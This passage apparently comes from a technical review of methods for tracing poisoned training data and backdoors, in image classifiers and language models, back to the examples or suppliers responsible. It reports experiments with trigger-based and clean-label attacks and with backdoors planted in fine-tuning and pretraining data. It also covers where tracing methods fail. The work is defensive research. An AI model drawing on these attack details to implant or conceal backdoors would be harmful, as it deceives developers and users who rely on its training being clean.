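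One of the three explanations Li, Zhao and colleagues offer is that fine-tuning may not reach the minimum that the theory assumes. In their experiments, the influence scores fluctuated as training went on. Another explanation is that the methods approximate the curvature badly. Damping (the constant added to make the curvature matrix invertible) can outweigh the curvature itself, which reduces the method to little more than a dot product of gradients.

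Their third explanation, that changes in parameters do not reflect changes in behaviour, is less convincing. They observed that fine-tuning on harmful data moved the parameters about as far as fine-tuning on harmless data, although only the harmful data made the model unsafe. But this compares only the distance the parameters moved, and an influence function also accounts for direction because it multiplies the shift by the query's gradient.

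Defenders of influence functions reply that some of these tests are unfair. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the earlier image experiments and the measures used to judge the scores. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Juhan Bae and colleagues that standard fixes such as damping change what influence functions estimate, so it is no longer the leave-one-out effect. The scores might therefore disagree with leave-one-out retraining partly because the two measure different quantities. This explanation doesn't much help an investigator, who still wants to know what would have happened without the poison.

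### How much better curvature repairs

The more practical reply is that the failures come from crude approximations of the curvature. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, 2025) tested this in a controlled classification task and found that better approximations consistently gave better scores. Li, Zhao and colleagues did not test EK-FAC, which approximates the curvature more closely than many methods that use less compute. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters and found it competitive with methods that need much more compute. This is evidence that EK-FAC approximates the influence formula well, but it doesn't show that the formula predicts the results of retraining.

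Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction. They kept the test sentences that only the model trained with the construction handled correctly, and checked whether influence scores found the training sentences responsible. K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, did best on all four constructions, and gradient similarity without curvature consistently did worst. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked examples contained the construction. For reflexives like "The boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, compared with 100% for a keyword search.

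The version of the two-weight model with one mislabelled example shows how curvature can help find poisoned examples. Its Hessian has rows (201,1) and (1,1), because 201 examples use the first weight and only one uses the second, the trigger weight. Multiplying by H⁻¹ changes the poisoned example's score from 0.0008 to 0.0004 and the mislabelled example's from 0.04 to 0, so the poisoned example correctly ranks first. But if the damping, λ, is more than about 2, the mislabelled example ranks first again, because 2 is small compared with the 201 along the first weight but large compared with the 1 along the trigger weight. Damping that seems negligible for the model as a whole can therefore remove the correction along the weights a backdoor uses.

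Even good curvature estimates may not predict the effect of deleting the highest-ranked examples. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used EK-FAC to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning data for each of four language models, looking for examples that affected how often the model declined to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their answers changed the behaviour much more than rewriting the answers in randomly chosen examples, so the scores had evidently found examples that could influence the behaviour. Deleting them may not have changed it reliably because many other examples taught the model the same habit. Deletion should have a clearer effect on a backdoor if the investigator finds nearly all of the poison, because clean data rarely teach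 the model to react to the trigger.

More accurate curvature estimates have so far helped only modestly on poisoned data. In Tailor and colleagues' experiment, EK-FAC found almost six times as many of the relevant images as a plain dot product of gradients, but it still missed 94% of them.

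## Tracing backdoors in image and other classifiers

Much of the research on tracing concerns classifiers, because researchers can poison and retrain a small classifier many times. The query is also simple, consisting of an input and the wrong label the model gave it. Since a redundant poisoned example has almost no effect by itself, the methods that have worked best either judge examples in groups or use scores that don't shrink once the model has learned an example.

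### Discarding innocent data until the poison is left

In 2021 Shan and colleagues proposed tracing by elimination. It is hard to measure how much each example contributed to a bad output, but easier to recognise a large group that contributed nothing. An investigator who keeps discarding such groups should end up with the poison. The procedure has five steps:

1. For every training example, compute the gradient that would make the model forget it, meaning that the model would give every label the same probability.
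2. Use k-means to split the examples into two clusters with similar gradients.
3. Unlearn one cluster by fine-tuning a copy of the model. The copy learns to give all labels equal probability on that cluster and to keep the original labels on the rest of the training data.
4. Run the copy on the query. If it is at least as confident in the wrong label as the original model was, discard the cluster as innocent.
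5. Split the remaining examples again, and repeat until no cluster can be discarded. The examples that are left are the suspects.

The gradient in step 1 covers only the model's last layer. If p is the list of probabilities that the model gives to the labels, u is the list of equal probabilities and h is the representation that enters the last layer, the gradient is

(p − u)hᵀ.

The ordinary training gradient is (p − y)hᵀ, where y is 1 for the example's label and 0 for the others, so it vanishes once the model has learned the example. By contrast, p − u is large when the model is confident, so low-loss examples aren't penalized. With ten labels, its entries are about 0.9 for the predicted label and −0.1 for each of the others. Two examples have similar gradients if the model gives them the same label and represents them similarly, which should be true of examples that share a trigger.

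For the test in step 4, let F be the original model, F⁻ the copy that has unlearned the cluster, and (x, y) the query, where y is now the wrong label. The cluster counts as innocent if

ℓ(F(x), y) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(x), y),

where ℓ is the loss. In one experiment, the trigger was a yellow square on CIFAR-10 photographs. The average loss on the query was 0.09 for the original model, 0.02 after unlearning an innocent cluster and 6.91 after unlearning a poisoned one. These losses correspond to a confidence in the wrong label of about 91%, 98% and 0.1%.

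The model becomes more confident when innocent data disappear because poison then makes up a larger share of the rest. Shan and colleagues prove a version of this. Suppose a fraction α of the training data is clean, and let P be the trained model's loss on triggered inputs with the attacker's label, so that a low P means a strong attack. Let α′ and P′ be the same quantities after removing a cluster and retraining. If each model is the best possible one for its own mixture of data, then

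(α − α′)(P − P′) ≥ 0.

If the attack became stronger after a cluster was removed (P′ < P), the clean fraction of the remaining data cannot have risen, so the removed cluster was no more poisoned than the data as a whole. It could still have contained some poisoned examples. Shan and colleagues write that the discarded clusters contained only clean data in practice, but their recall was slightly below 100%, so a few poisoned examples must have been discarded too.

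The proof also assumes that the share of poison is what matters, but in the language-model experiments of Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned documents mattered much more. If clean data hardly dilute a backdoor, unlearning an innocent cluster should barely change the loss. Random variation could then push the loss slightly above its original value, and the cluster would fail the test. Allowing a small tolerance would probably solve this, because unlearning poison raised the loss by almost seven.

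### Six attacks and nine tasks

The researchers tested the method on six attacks, three of them clean-label, with datasets of up to 2.6 million examples. Witches' Brew and Bullseye Polytope, in the table below, are clean-label attacks that use no trigger. They alter training images almost invisibly so that the model misclassifies one chosen photograph.

| Attack | Data | Share poisoned | Precision | Recall |
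|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square (BadNets) | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| Yellow square (BadNets) | ImageNet | 10% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Optimised patch (Trojan) | Faces | 10% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Eyeglasses | Faces | 10% | 99.5% | 97.1% |
| Clean-label backdoor | Malware | 1% | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Witches' Brew | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| Witches' Brew | ImageNet | 1% | 99.1% | 97.9% |
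| Bullseye Polytope | CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| Bullseye Polytope | ImageNet | 0.01% | 99.3% | 97.4% |

An influence function traced the yellow-square attack on CIFAR-10 with precision and recall below 69%. On ImageNet, it had not finished after 15 days on four GPUs, while elimination took under two and a half hours on one.

Shan and colleagues also tried existing screens after the attack. Spectral signatures did well on the yellow square, with 95% precision and 92% recall on CIFAR-10, but had only 43% precision on the eyeglasses and 2% on the malware. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model, did slightly better on the yellow square in CIFAR-10 but found no trigger in the eyeglasses and malware attacks. Spectral signatures, like elimination, use internal representations, so elimination's advantage may come largely from replaying the incident after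 each split.

The three image backdoors are easier to trace than the figures suggest, because 10% of the training data was poisoned. In CIFAR-10 that is about 5,000 images, as many as each genuine label has, and k-means is good at finding a group of that size. Only the malware backdoor used less poison. The researchers averaged over 1,000 incidents per task, but the backdoor incidents generally came from ten versions of each attack, with 100 incidents per version, so they are closer to ten independent tests than to a thousand.

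The Bullseye Polytope results are more impressive. The poisoned images made up only 0.01% of CIFAR-10, or five out of 50,000, and the method found nearly all of them. It needed about 11 rounds of splitting, compared with three for the yellow square, because the poisoned images lay in the gaps between clusters of clean ones. The images it missed seem to have contributed little to the attack. Allowing larger changes to each poisoned image raised the attack success rate from 29% to 98% and recall from 95% to 99%.

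### Why crude unlearning helps

Redundant poison looks like a serious problem for elimination. If k-means splits 500 poisoned images evenly between two clusters and 250 are enough for the backdoor, removing just one cluster and retraining would leave the backdoor intact. The test could then wrongly rule out both clusters as sources of the backdoor.

*UTrace*, published in 2024, contains an analysis that suggests why this need not happen. The fine-tuning in step 3 does more than remove the images. It trains the model to have no opinion about them, and since they carry the trigger, this contradicts the remaining poison. In an idealised case where the trigger never appears in clean data, unlearning a share s of the poison changes the probability of the attacker's label from p to

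p + s(1/C − p),

where C is the number of labels. With ten labels and p = 1, unlearning a quarter of the poison lowers the probability to 0.775, and unlearning half lowers it to 0.55. True retraining without the same images would leave it at 1. A more faithful form of unlearning would therefore be worse for tracing.

This protection can fail when the model is very sure of the attacker's label. The loss on the query is then close to zero, and *UTrace* found that unlearning clean data could change it by several orders of magnitude. A test based on small differences in loss can therefore wrongly identify that data as responsible.

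### Scoring a set by the certainty it provides

Elimination depends on k-means to put the poisoned examples together. The group score of Tailor and colleagues, which found all 50 relevant images on CIFAR-10, does not. They treat the trained network as a linear model whose features are the gradients of its output. For such a model, Bayesian statistics gives a formula for the variance v of the output on the query, which measures how uncertain the model is. The score of a set S is

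I(S) = ½ ln(v(D without S) / v(D)),

where D is the whole training set. An investigator starts with an empty set and keeps adding the example that raises the score most.

The trigger weight in the previous section's model shows how this score handles redundancy. With 250 identical poisoned examples, a standard penalty on large weights and a noise level of 1, the variance of the trigger weight is 1/251. Removing one example raises it to 1/250, and removing all 250 raises it to 1. The score is therefore about 0.002 for one poisoned example and 2.76 for all 250 together, over five times the sum of their individual scores.

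Because the variance doesn't depend on the training labels, the score can find clean-label poison. For the same reason, it can't distinguish an example that trained the model to give the wrong answer from one that trained it to give the right answer on a similar input. A correctly labelled photograph that happened to contain the trigger could score as highly as a poisoned one.

Tailor and colleagues also developed a faster version that measures how much certainty the set would provide alone. It placed 97.4% of the relevant images in its top 50, and an investigator could run it as a series of searches in a database of compressed gradients. Both versions have a setting for the assumed noise, which the researchers tuned on held-out data, but an investigator with a single incident may have no suitable data for tuning it.

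Influence functions did better in this experiment on a less demanding measure, mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant image. Influence functions with EK-FAC scored 0.50, which is what a method would get if that image always came second. A random ranking scored 0.05. So although influence functions found under 6% of the poison, they often ranked a poisoned image near the top. That might be enough if the trigger is visible, because an investigator who notices the same black-and-white pattern in the query and in a highly ranked training image can search the rest of the data for it.

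### Tracing to contributors

To find the responsible supplier, an investigator can treat each supplier's dataset as one group. *UTrace* and an earlier system, Camel, do this for data hidden by cryptography. Camel unlearns each supplier's data in turn and checks whether the mistake disappears.

UTrace compares gradients instead. It scores every example with GAS, the normalised version of TracInCP, and then ranks the owners by the average of their k highest scores. It averages only the top scores because an attacker may poison only a tiny part of a dataset. Suppose five of an owner's 5,000 images are poisoned, and these score 0.9 while the clean ones score 0.1. The average over the whole dataset is 0.1008, barely above an honest owner's 0.1, but the average of the top 32 is 0.225. A k of 32 worked well for several attacks on CIFAR-10. With k below 16, the average could leave out poisoned images,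 and when k was too large, clean images outweighed them.

To turn the ranking into accusations, they set a threshold that should accuse an innocent owner about 0.1% of the time. They divided CIFAR-10 among ten owners and spread the poison over one to four of them. The table gives recall, here the share of malicious owners that each method accused:

| Attack | Unlearning, one malicious owner | Unlearning, four | UTrace, one malicious owner | UTrace, four |
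|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Mislabelled subgroup | 92.1% | 1.6% | 72.2% | 24.0% |
| Witches' Brew | 25.0% | 0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent (clean-label backdoor) | 79.4% | 9.4% | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Unlearning identified every malicious owner in the BadNets attack, as the formula for crude unlearning suggests. But it also wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of innocent owners, compared with at most 0.02% for UTrace. In the subgroup attack, where the attacker mislabels one kind of image, spreading the poison over four owners hurt unlearning much more. Unlearning one owner's data leaves the other owners' copies in place, whereas an example's gradient score for a given model doesn't depend on whether another owner has a copy.

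Neither method reliably identified owners who planted clean-label poison, though unlearning was clearly better on Sleeper Agent. The threshold partly explains the misses. When four owners took part in the Witches' Brew attack, UTrace flagged none of them, yet it ranked a malicious owner first in every test. An investigator who examined owners in ranked order would therefore have started with a malicious one each time.

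The results were similar for text and malware. For one text backdoor triggered by writing style, UTrace had a recall of 81%, compared with 5% for unlearning. For a malware backdoor, the figures were 98% and 6%. But in the image experiments, the owners had almost the same mix of labels, whereas real contributors often specialise. A hospital that treats mostly rare diseases, for example, could have a high score because its data is unusual, even if none of it is poisoned. The researchers also set the threshold using models trained on clean data, which a developer who suspects poisoning may not have.

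Saving compressed gradients during training lets data owners delete their data afterwards. Computing these gradients for CIFAR-10 under cryptographic protection took 374 hours assuming the servers follow the protocol, and 1,372 hours with protection against servers that deviate from it, roughly half of Camel's preparation time. After that, tracing one incident took less than four minutes on a local network. The researchers saved the gradients at evenly spaced points in training, without knowing when the model might learn a backdoor. If it learned one between two of those points, the saved gradients might capture little of it.

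### Finding the attacked inputs

Elimination, group scores and UTrace all require somebody to report a mistake first. Hammoudeh and Lowd designed FIT, a "framework for identifying targets", to look for the attacked inputs too. They reason that an attacker who can add only a few training examples needs each of them to affect the target strongly. An ordinary input's label mostly comes from many weak influences, so an input with an unusual number of very strong ones is suspicious.

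FIT works as follows:

1. Choose a set of inputs to check, and compute the GAS score of every training example for each input.
2. Convert an input's scores v_i into anomaly scores (v_i − m)/Q, where m is the median and Q measures how spread out the scores are.
3. Record the κth largest anomaly score for each input, and rank the inputs by it.
4. Take the most suspicious input, delete the training examples with anomaly scores above a cutoff, and retrain.
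5. Recompute the scores and repeat until the model no longer gives that input the suspicious label.

The median and Q are useful because a small group of extreme scores barely changes them. Poisoned examples would shift an average and inflate a standard deviation, which would partly hide the poison. Step 3 uses the κth largest score because one very influential example is not unusual. If κ is 10 and there are 10,000 clean examples with normally distributed scores, the tenth largest anomaly score is about 3. If 50 poisoned examples have scores of 8, the tenth largest is at least 8. An attack with fewer than κ poisoned examples is much harder to detect.

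Hammoudeh and Lowd tested four attacks, which used less poison than Shan and colleagues' image backdoors:

- In the speech attack, a burst of white noise at the start of a recording made the model hear the next higher digit. About 1% of the data was poisoned for each digit.
- In the image backdoor, the triggers were changed pixels or a faint pattern over the whole photograph, and 150 of 10,000 images were poisoned.
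- In the text attack, 50 poisoned film reviews among more than 67,000 changed how the model judged a chosen phrase. The model was RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters.
- In a clean-label attack on photographs, 50 of 25,000 images were poisoned to make the model misclassify one chosen image.

When given the attacked input, GAS and its layer-by-layer version ranked the poisoned examples almost perfectly for speech and text, even though only 0.07% of the text data was poisoned. They also found most of the poisoned examples in the two image attacks, and did much better than the unnormalised methods. Influence functions and representer points did especially badly on text.

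Starting from the attacked input is useful because screening the whole training set can delete many clean images. Deep k-NN, a screen designed for the clean-label attack, deletes images whose nearest neighbours have a different label. It can stop the attack, but it removed up to 4.3% of the clean images on average. With 50 poisoned images among 25,000, that is about 1,070 clean images, so fewer than 5% of the deleted images were poisoned, even if it caught all 50.

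The complete procedure also has to find the attacked input. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that finding one target and removing its poison disabled the attack on almost all its other targets. This result matters most for a backdoor, because an attacker can put the trigger on any number of inputs. Success on the identified input proves very little, since step 5 continues until that input's label changes.

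A changed label also doesn't prove that the deleted data were poisoned. Tailor and colleagues took ordinary images that a model classified correctly, deleted the training images that various methods ranked as most important for each, and retrained. The retrained models misclassified many of the images, although nobody had attacked the data. Deleting enough of the examples that support any prediction can change it, so the number of deletions matters. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest setting a maximum number of deletions, beyond which a person should examine the case.

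FIT takes a lot of computation because it scores every training example for each input it checks. For the text model, Hammoudeh and Lowd reduced this by ranking the inputs roughly with very few checkpoints, then applying the full method only to the most suspicious ones. This could miss a target if its poisoned training examples had a low loss at those checkpoints, though normalising the gradients makes that less likely.

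### Requirements and results

The methods answer somewhat different questions and faced different attacks, so the results in the table do not rank them against one another.

| Method | What it needs | Share of data poisoned in tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination by clustering and unlearning (2021) | One incident, the final model, all training data and the ability to fine-tune | 10% for image backdoors; 1% for the malware backdoor; 0.01–1% for targeted attacks | Precision of at least 98.4% and recall of at least 96.8% |
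| FIT (2022) | A set of inputs that includes an attacked one, saved checkpoints, all training data and the ability to retrain | 0.07–1.5% | Almost perfect rankings of the poison for speech and text, and most of the poison found for images, when the attacked input was known |
| UTrace (2024) | One incident, checkpoints with saved gradients, and a record of who supplied each example | 5% for BadNets; low rates for clean-label attacks | With four malicious owners, recall of 95.5% for BadNets but almost zero for clean-label attacks |
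| Group score based on certainty (2026) | One incident, the final model and all training data | 1%, with 50 images per trigger | All 50 relevant images in the top 50 |

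## Tracing backdoors in language models

Unlike a poisoned classifier, which outputs a single wrong label, a poisoned language model outputs a passage of text, most of which might have been the same without the poison. Suppose a backdoored assistant answers a question about gardening with 200 ordinary words and one malicious link. The usual query loss covers every word of the answer, so its gradient mostly reflects the gardening advice, and a method that compares gradients will tend to return training examples about gardening. An investigator can compute the loss on the suspicious words alone, but must identify them first.

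The investigator also has to choose which stage of training to search. A search of the fine-tuning data would have found none of the poison behind Hu and colleagues' agent backdoors, because it was all in the pretraining corpus. The most effective poisoned documents stated the rule in prose instead of demonstrating it. Hu and colleagues compare this with earlier work in which models came to act on a claim after training on documents that only asserted it.

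Language models also have far more training data to search than classifiers do. The best gradient scores for classifiers used checkpoints saved during training, but people who investigate a released language model usually have only its final weights. Most tests of tracing in language models have therefore used fine-tuning datasets, which are small enough for researchers to poison, search and retrain on.

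### Comparing how answers begin

The most impressive result comes from *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, by four researchers who had earlier found influence functions unreliable in 7-billion-parameter models. They fine-tuned three open chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 5,000 everyday instructions. They poisoned 250 of these (5%) by putting a short trigger at the start of the instruction and changing the sentiment of the answer. The backdoor worked on more than 99% of new instructions with the trigger.

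Their method, RepT, gives each example a signature made of two vectors from one layer of the model:

1. The first vector, h, is the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. It summarises the input just before the answer starts.
2. The second, g, is the gradient of the loss with respect to the internal state at the first token of the answer. It describes how that state would have to change to make the answer more likely.
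3. The score of training example i is the cosine similarity between its signature and the query's, cos([h_q, g_q], [h_i, g_i]).

To choose the layer, the researchers run a few examples through the model and measure how similar each layer's output is to the previous layer's. They pick the layer with the lowest similarity, or the last layer if none stands out.

They compared RepT with six gradient methods on the backdoor and on two other tasks. In one, they mixed 250 harmful conversations into 4,750 harmless ones. In the other, they mixed 100 answers containing a false fact, such as the wrong chemical symbol for silver, into 900 correct ones. The table gives the range of AUPRC across models for RepT and four of the other methods:

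| Method | Harmful examples | Backdoor | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | about 0.05 | about 0.05 | about 0.10 |
| Influence function | 0.09–0.22 | 0.04–0.06 | 0.41–0.66 |
| TracIn | 0.12–0.26 | 0.05–0.07 | 0.54–0.74 |
| LoGRA | 0.05–0.21 | 0.04–0.05 | 0.40–0.75 |
| LESS | 0.59–0.73 | 0.05–0.11 | 0.25–0.51 |
| RepT | over 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.93–1.00 |

These figures measure the area over only the top part of each ranking, so they are not strictly comparable with other AUPRCs. But at least 99.7% of RepT's top 250 examples in the backdoor task were poisoned, while the gradient methods did little better than chance.

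The researchers blame the similarity between the clean and poisoned examples. Harmful conversations differ from everyday instructions in subject and tone, so even a crude comparison can separate the two, but a poisoned instruction is an everyday instruction with a small change. A slight overlap in subject can outweigh that change. Suppose the backdoor contributes a part of length 1 to the gradient of every poisoned answer, and the ordinary content contributes a part of length 5 at right angles to it. A query and a poisoned example on unrelated subjects then have a cosine of 1/26, or about 0.04. Now take a clean example on a slightly related subject, whose ordinary part has a cosine of 0.1 with the query's. Its overall cosine with the query is about 0.10, so it ranks above the poisoned example.

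If the backdoor dominates at the first token of the answer, reversing the two lengths there, the cosines become 0.96 for the poisoned example and 0.02 for the clean one. This is probably why RepT works better with two well-chosen positions than with an average over all tokens. The researchers also found that short answers have larger gradients, which distorts the results of any method that uses plain dot products. This distortion can't fully explain the failures on the backdoor task, because LESS uses cosines and failed there too.

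The same choice of positions could be a weakness. In the attacks that Zhao and colleagues used to test GradSentry, the model answered correctly and added a malicious link at the end. The first token of such an answer is normal, so g would carry little information about the backdoor. RepT would then depend on h, which might still reflect the trigger.

The backdoor in this test was also easy to find by other means. Every query and all 250 poisoned examples began with the same trigger, so an investigator who guessed that the first word mattered could have found the examples by searching for it. The six competing methods all use parameter gradients, and the researchers didn't include a keyword search or a plain comparison of internal representations. They tested h and g separately on the harmful conversations, where the two worked best together, but not on the backdoor. In their earlier study,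 comparing internal representations nearly always found an example with the right trigger, which suggests that h alone might have done well here. A backdoor triggered by the length of the input would be a harder and more informative test.

RepT takes much less computation than most competing methods because it needs the gradient at one layer instead of for every parameter. On a fully fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, it took 26 minutes, while LESS took 140 hours. RepT can also score the individual tokens of a suspicious example, and in the silver test these scores picked out the wrong symbol in a training answer. However, the scores come from gradients at the answer's tokens, so they would show an investigator the suspicious part of an answer but not the trigger in the prompt.

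*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods in language models, gives some reason to be cautious about near-perfect scores. It covers selecting training data, filtering toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts. No method was best at everything, baselines that do not estimate influence were sometimes good enough, and the results depended heavily on how the test was designed. The benchmark came out a few months before RepT and does not test backdoors, so it does not contradict RepT's result. But it identifies shared wording as a bias in tracing tests, and the RepT backdoor test has that bias.

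### Searching fine-tuning data without a query

Two other methods apply influence scores before anyone has reported a bad output to use as the query. They instead measure each training example's influence on a set of ordinary test inputs, and then need a way to tell suspicious influence from normal influence.

In *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function*, Li (2025) looks for poisoned training examples by reversing the meaning of test inputs and finding examples whose strong influence does not reverse. Suppose a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative. A normal training example that links praise with "positive" should make that answer more likely for "the film was wonderful" and less likely for "not: the film was wonderful". A poisoned example that links a particular name with "positive" should make that answer more likely for both versions of a review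 that contains the name.

In a test on 1,000 reviews, 3.3% of them poisoned, the method with one reversal flagged about 940. Its recall was 100%, but its precision was only 3.5%. Li then combined six transformations, including negation, antonyms and paraphrases. Flagging the examples whose influence varied most across the transformations gave 100% recall and 66% precision. Flagging only examples that looked suspicious under several kinds of transformation gave 91% recall and 100% precision.

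The results are good, but the explanation for them is now less clear. The original idea was that a poisoned example's influence stays the same when the meaning changes, but the variance version flags examples whose influence changes a great deal. Li argues that different transformations interact differently with the trigger. That might be true, but it is nearly the opposite of the original prediction, and the test involved only about 33 poisoned examples. Li did not have enough memory to run the full method on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. A simple threshold had 100% recall and 5.9% precision when 5% of the data was poisoned, so it must have flagged about 85% of the data.

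A test on mathematical word problems was closer to a real investigation. Li poisoned 1% of the training problems. Six of the ten highest-ranked examples were poisoned, but only 15 of the top 100 were. After Li deleted those 100 and retrained, the model never gave the attacker's answer, even though the training set has about 7,500 problems and roughly 60 poisoned ones must have remained. Perhaps the 15 mattered most, or 60 were too few to implant the backdoor reliably. Deleting 100 random problems and retraining would help rule out chance.

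Li also tried deleting the examples with the highest loss, a simpler defence from earlier work. None of the 1,000 highest-loss examples were poisoned, which fits the earlier observation that backdoor examples usually have a low loss.

Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, worked on models that summarise documents. Their attackers altered summaries in the fine-tuning data so that the model would reverse the sentiment of a text, add toxic language, change facts or introduce demographic bias. The defence has two steps:

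1. Estimate each training pair's average influence on 1,000 clean validation documents with DataInf, and keep the 20% with the strongest influence, whether positive or negative.
2. Check the meaning of those pairs with existing classifiers. The checks compare the sentiment of the document and the summary, look for toxic language, test whether the document supports the summary's facts, and measure whether the summary describes some groups more negatively than others. A pair is suspicious if it fails any check.

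Across nine models, with 10% of the data poisoned, the first step kept between 71% and 86% of the poisoned pairs. After the second step, the reported precision was 86–96% and recall was 84–94%. These recall figures cannot be right if the method works as described, because the second step only removes pairs from the list. For one model and attack, the first step kept 86% of the poisoned pairs, but the reported final recall is 93%. It is safer to treat the share kept by the first step as the upper limit on recall.

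The influence step contributes less to the precision than the meaning checks. With 10,000 pairs, 1,000 of them poisoned, the top 20% would contain about 800 poisoned and 1,200 clean pairs, a precision of 40%. To raise this to 92% while keeping all the poisoned pairs, the checks could wrongly flag only about 70 of the clean pairs, or 6%. If only 10 pairs were poisoned and each step's error rates stayed the same, the final list would contain 8 poisoned pairs and about 116 clean ones. The checks also require someone to guess in advance what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

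DataInf did much better here than in the RepT experiments, where its AUPRC on the backdoor was between 0.04 and 0.07, probably because the summarisation attacks have no trigger. They change the model's behaviour on ordinary documents, so influence on ordinary documents can reveal them. A well-made backdoor has almost no effect on inputs without the trigger, so its examples would have no special influence on Thota and Nilizadeh's validation set. In one of the sentiment experiments, Li chose the 100 test inputs with the most trigger words, which a defender could do only by knowing the trigger. Searching for a backdoor with influence scores still seems to require an input that activates it.

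### When the output does not resemble its cause

Reddy and colleagues tested tracing in a case where the query and the training data have almost nothing in common. They used two models, one Qwen and one Mistral, that other researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code. Using SimpleLoRIF, their simplified version of LoRIF, they scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples against each model's harmful answers. The experiment involved no attacker or trigger, but an attacker could also use training data that has almost nothing in common with the behavior it causes.

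The AUC, here the chance that an insecure example outranks a secure one, was 0.604 for Qwen and 0.865 for Mistral. The AUC also determines how far down the list the average culprit falls. If 250 culprits were mixed into a million clean examples and the scores separated them equally well, about 396,000 clean examples would rank above the average culprit at an AUC of 0.604, and 135,000 at 0.865. An investigator reading from the top would give up long before finding most of the culprits.

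The score is more useful when the responsible examples are common. In the experiment, half of the examples are insecure. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, about 66% of the top-scoring tenth would be insecure at an AUC of 0.604, and 96% at 0.865. 66% is better than the 50% expected by chance, but a high score would still be poor evidence that any single example is insecure.

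Even a weak score can distinguish two suppliers, because errors average out over many examples. On the same assumption, an AUC of 0.604 means that the average scores of the two groups differ by 0.37 standard deviations. If one supplier provided 100 insecure examples and the other provided 100 secure ones, the difference between their averages would be about 2.6 times its standard error. With 6,000 examples each, it would be about 20 times its standard error. But this works only if the suppliers' data are otherwise alike, as they were in this experiment. With real suppliers, a difference in subject or style could easily produce a larger gap than the insecure code did.

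A weak score can also be good enough for deleting a large part of a dataset. Reddy and colleagues used SimpleLoRIF to remove the 20% of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, whose gradients were closest to those of known unsafe answers. They then fine-tuned three small models on the rest and attacked them with automatically generated text meant to make models comply with harmful requests. The attack succeeded 37% of the time on the Qwen model, compared with 48% after training on all the data and 52% after deleting a random 20%. The other two models improved by seven or eight percentage points. The deleted examples together had evidently affected the models' safety, but there were almost 190,000 of them, and the experiment does not show which ones mattered.

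It is unclear why the score worked so much better for Mistral than for Qwen. An investigator could find out whether it works for a new model only by planting known examples and checking whether the score recovers them. The researchers also found that gradients from one model do not always help trace another model's answers.

### A few hundred documents in a whole corpus

No published experiment appears to have used attribution to recover a few hundred poisoned documents from a full pretraining corpus. The models that Souly and colleagues trained would suit such a test, because the positions of the 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents are known. The gibberish backdoor might be a fairly easy case, though, and a backdoor that switches the model's language would be a fairer test. Each poisoned document in the gibberish attack contained 400 to 900 random tokens, which no model can learn to predict,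 so the loss on those tokens stays high and the low-loss penalty should not hide the documents.

RepT's perfect score is weak evidence of how well it would search at this scale. One in 20 of its examples was poisoned (250 among 4,750 clean ones), compared with about one in a million documents in the largest corpus that Souly and colleagues used. Even if none of the 4,750 clean examples had outranked any poison, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/4,750, or about 0.06%, by a standard statistical bound. At that rate, 164,000 clean documents would rank above the poison in a corpus of 260 million. RepT also builds its signature from a prompt and an answer, which web pages don't have.

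The computation, at least, looks affordable for a large developer. A rough estimate for a corpus of 260 million documents scales up the 61 minutes that Reddy and colleagues needed for the 939,343 examples of Tulu 3 on eight H100 processors:

| Assumption | H100 hours |
|---|---|
| Same speed per document as in Tulu 3, with a 0.6-billion-parameter model | 2,250 |
| Documents twice as long as the Tulu 3 examples | 4,500 |
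| Also scored with a 13-billion-parameter model, with time proportional to size | 98,000 |

The last figure comes to about $245,000 at an assumed $2.50 per processor-hour, and a cluster of 1,000 processors would finish in about four days. The figure is probably too high, because small models use such processors inefficiently. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens takes about 14,000 H100 hours, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token and at 40% of the processor's top speed. Running the finished model once over the same text takes a third of that. SimpleLoRIF needs little more than this one pass, because it computes gradients only in the last four blocks of layers, so a well-optimised search might need only about 5,000 hours and cost about $12,000.

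Storage should not be a problem either. SimpleLoRIF stores 64 numbers for each weight matrix. With seven matrices in each of the four blocks and two bytes per number, the index for the whole corpus would take up a little under a terabyte. The developer could keep it and search it again after each new incident.

With ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, one search takes about 100 times the computation, though this remains a similar fraction of the computation the developer used for training. Scoring the documents with a small model would reduce the computation. Reddy and colleagues did this for Tulu 3, using a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the filtered data also made Llama and Olmo models safer. But they were searching for a broad tendency that many models share. A small model that has never learned the backdoor may not produce similar gradients for the query and the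 poisoned documents.

More seriously, the scores may not be accurate enough. To choose the number of blocks, Reddy and colleagues measured how well gradients predicted which mathematics problems a model would newly solve after training. With four blocks, the AUC was 0.684. If the scores separated poisoned documents from clean ones no better than that, a poisoned document would on average rank below about 80 million clean ones.

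### Why similar text is not a cause

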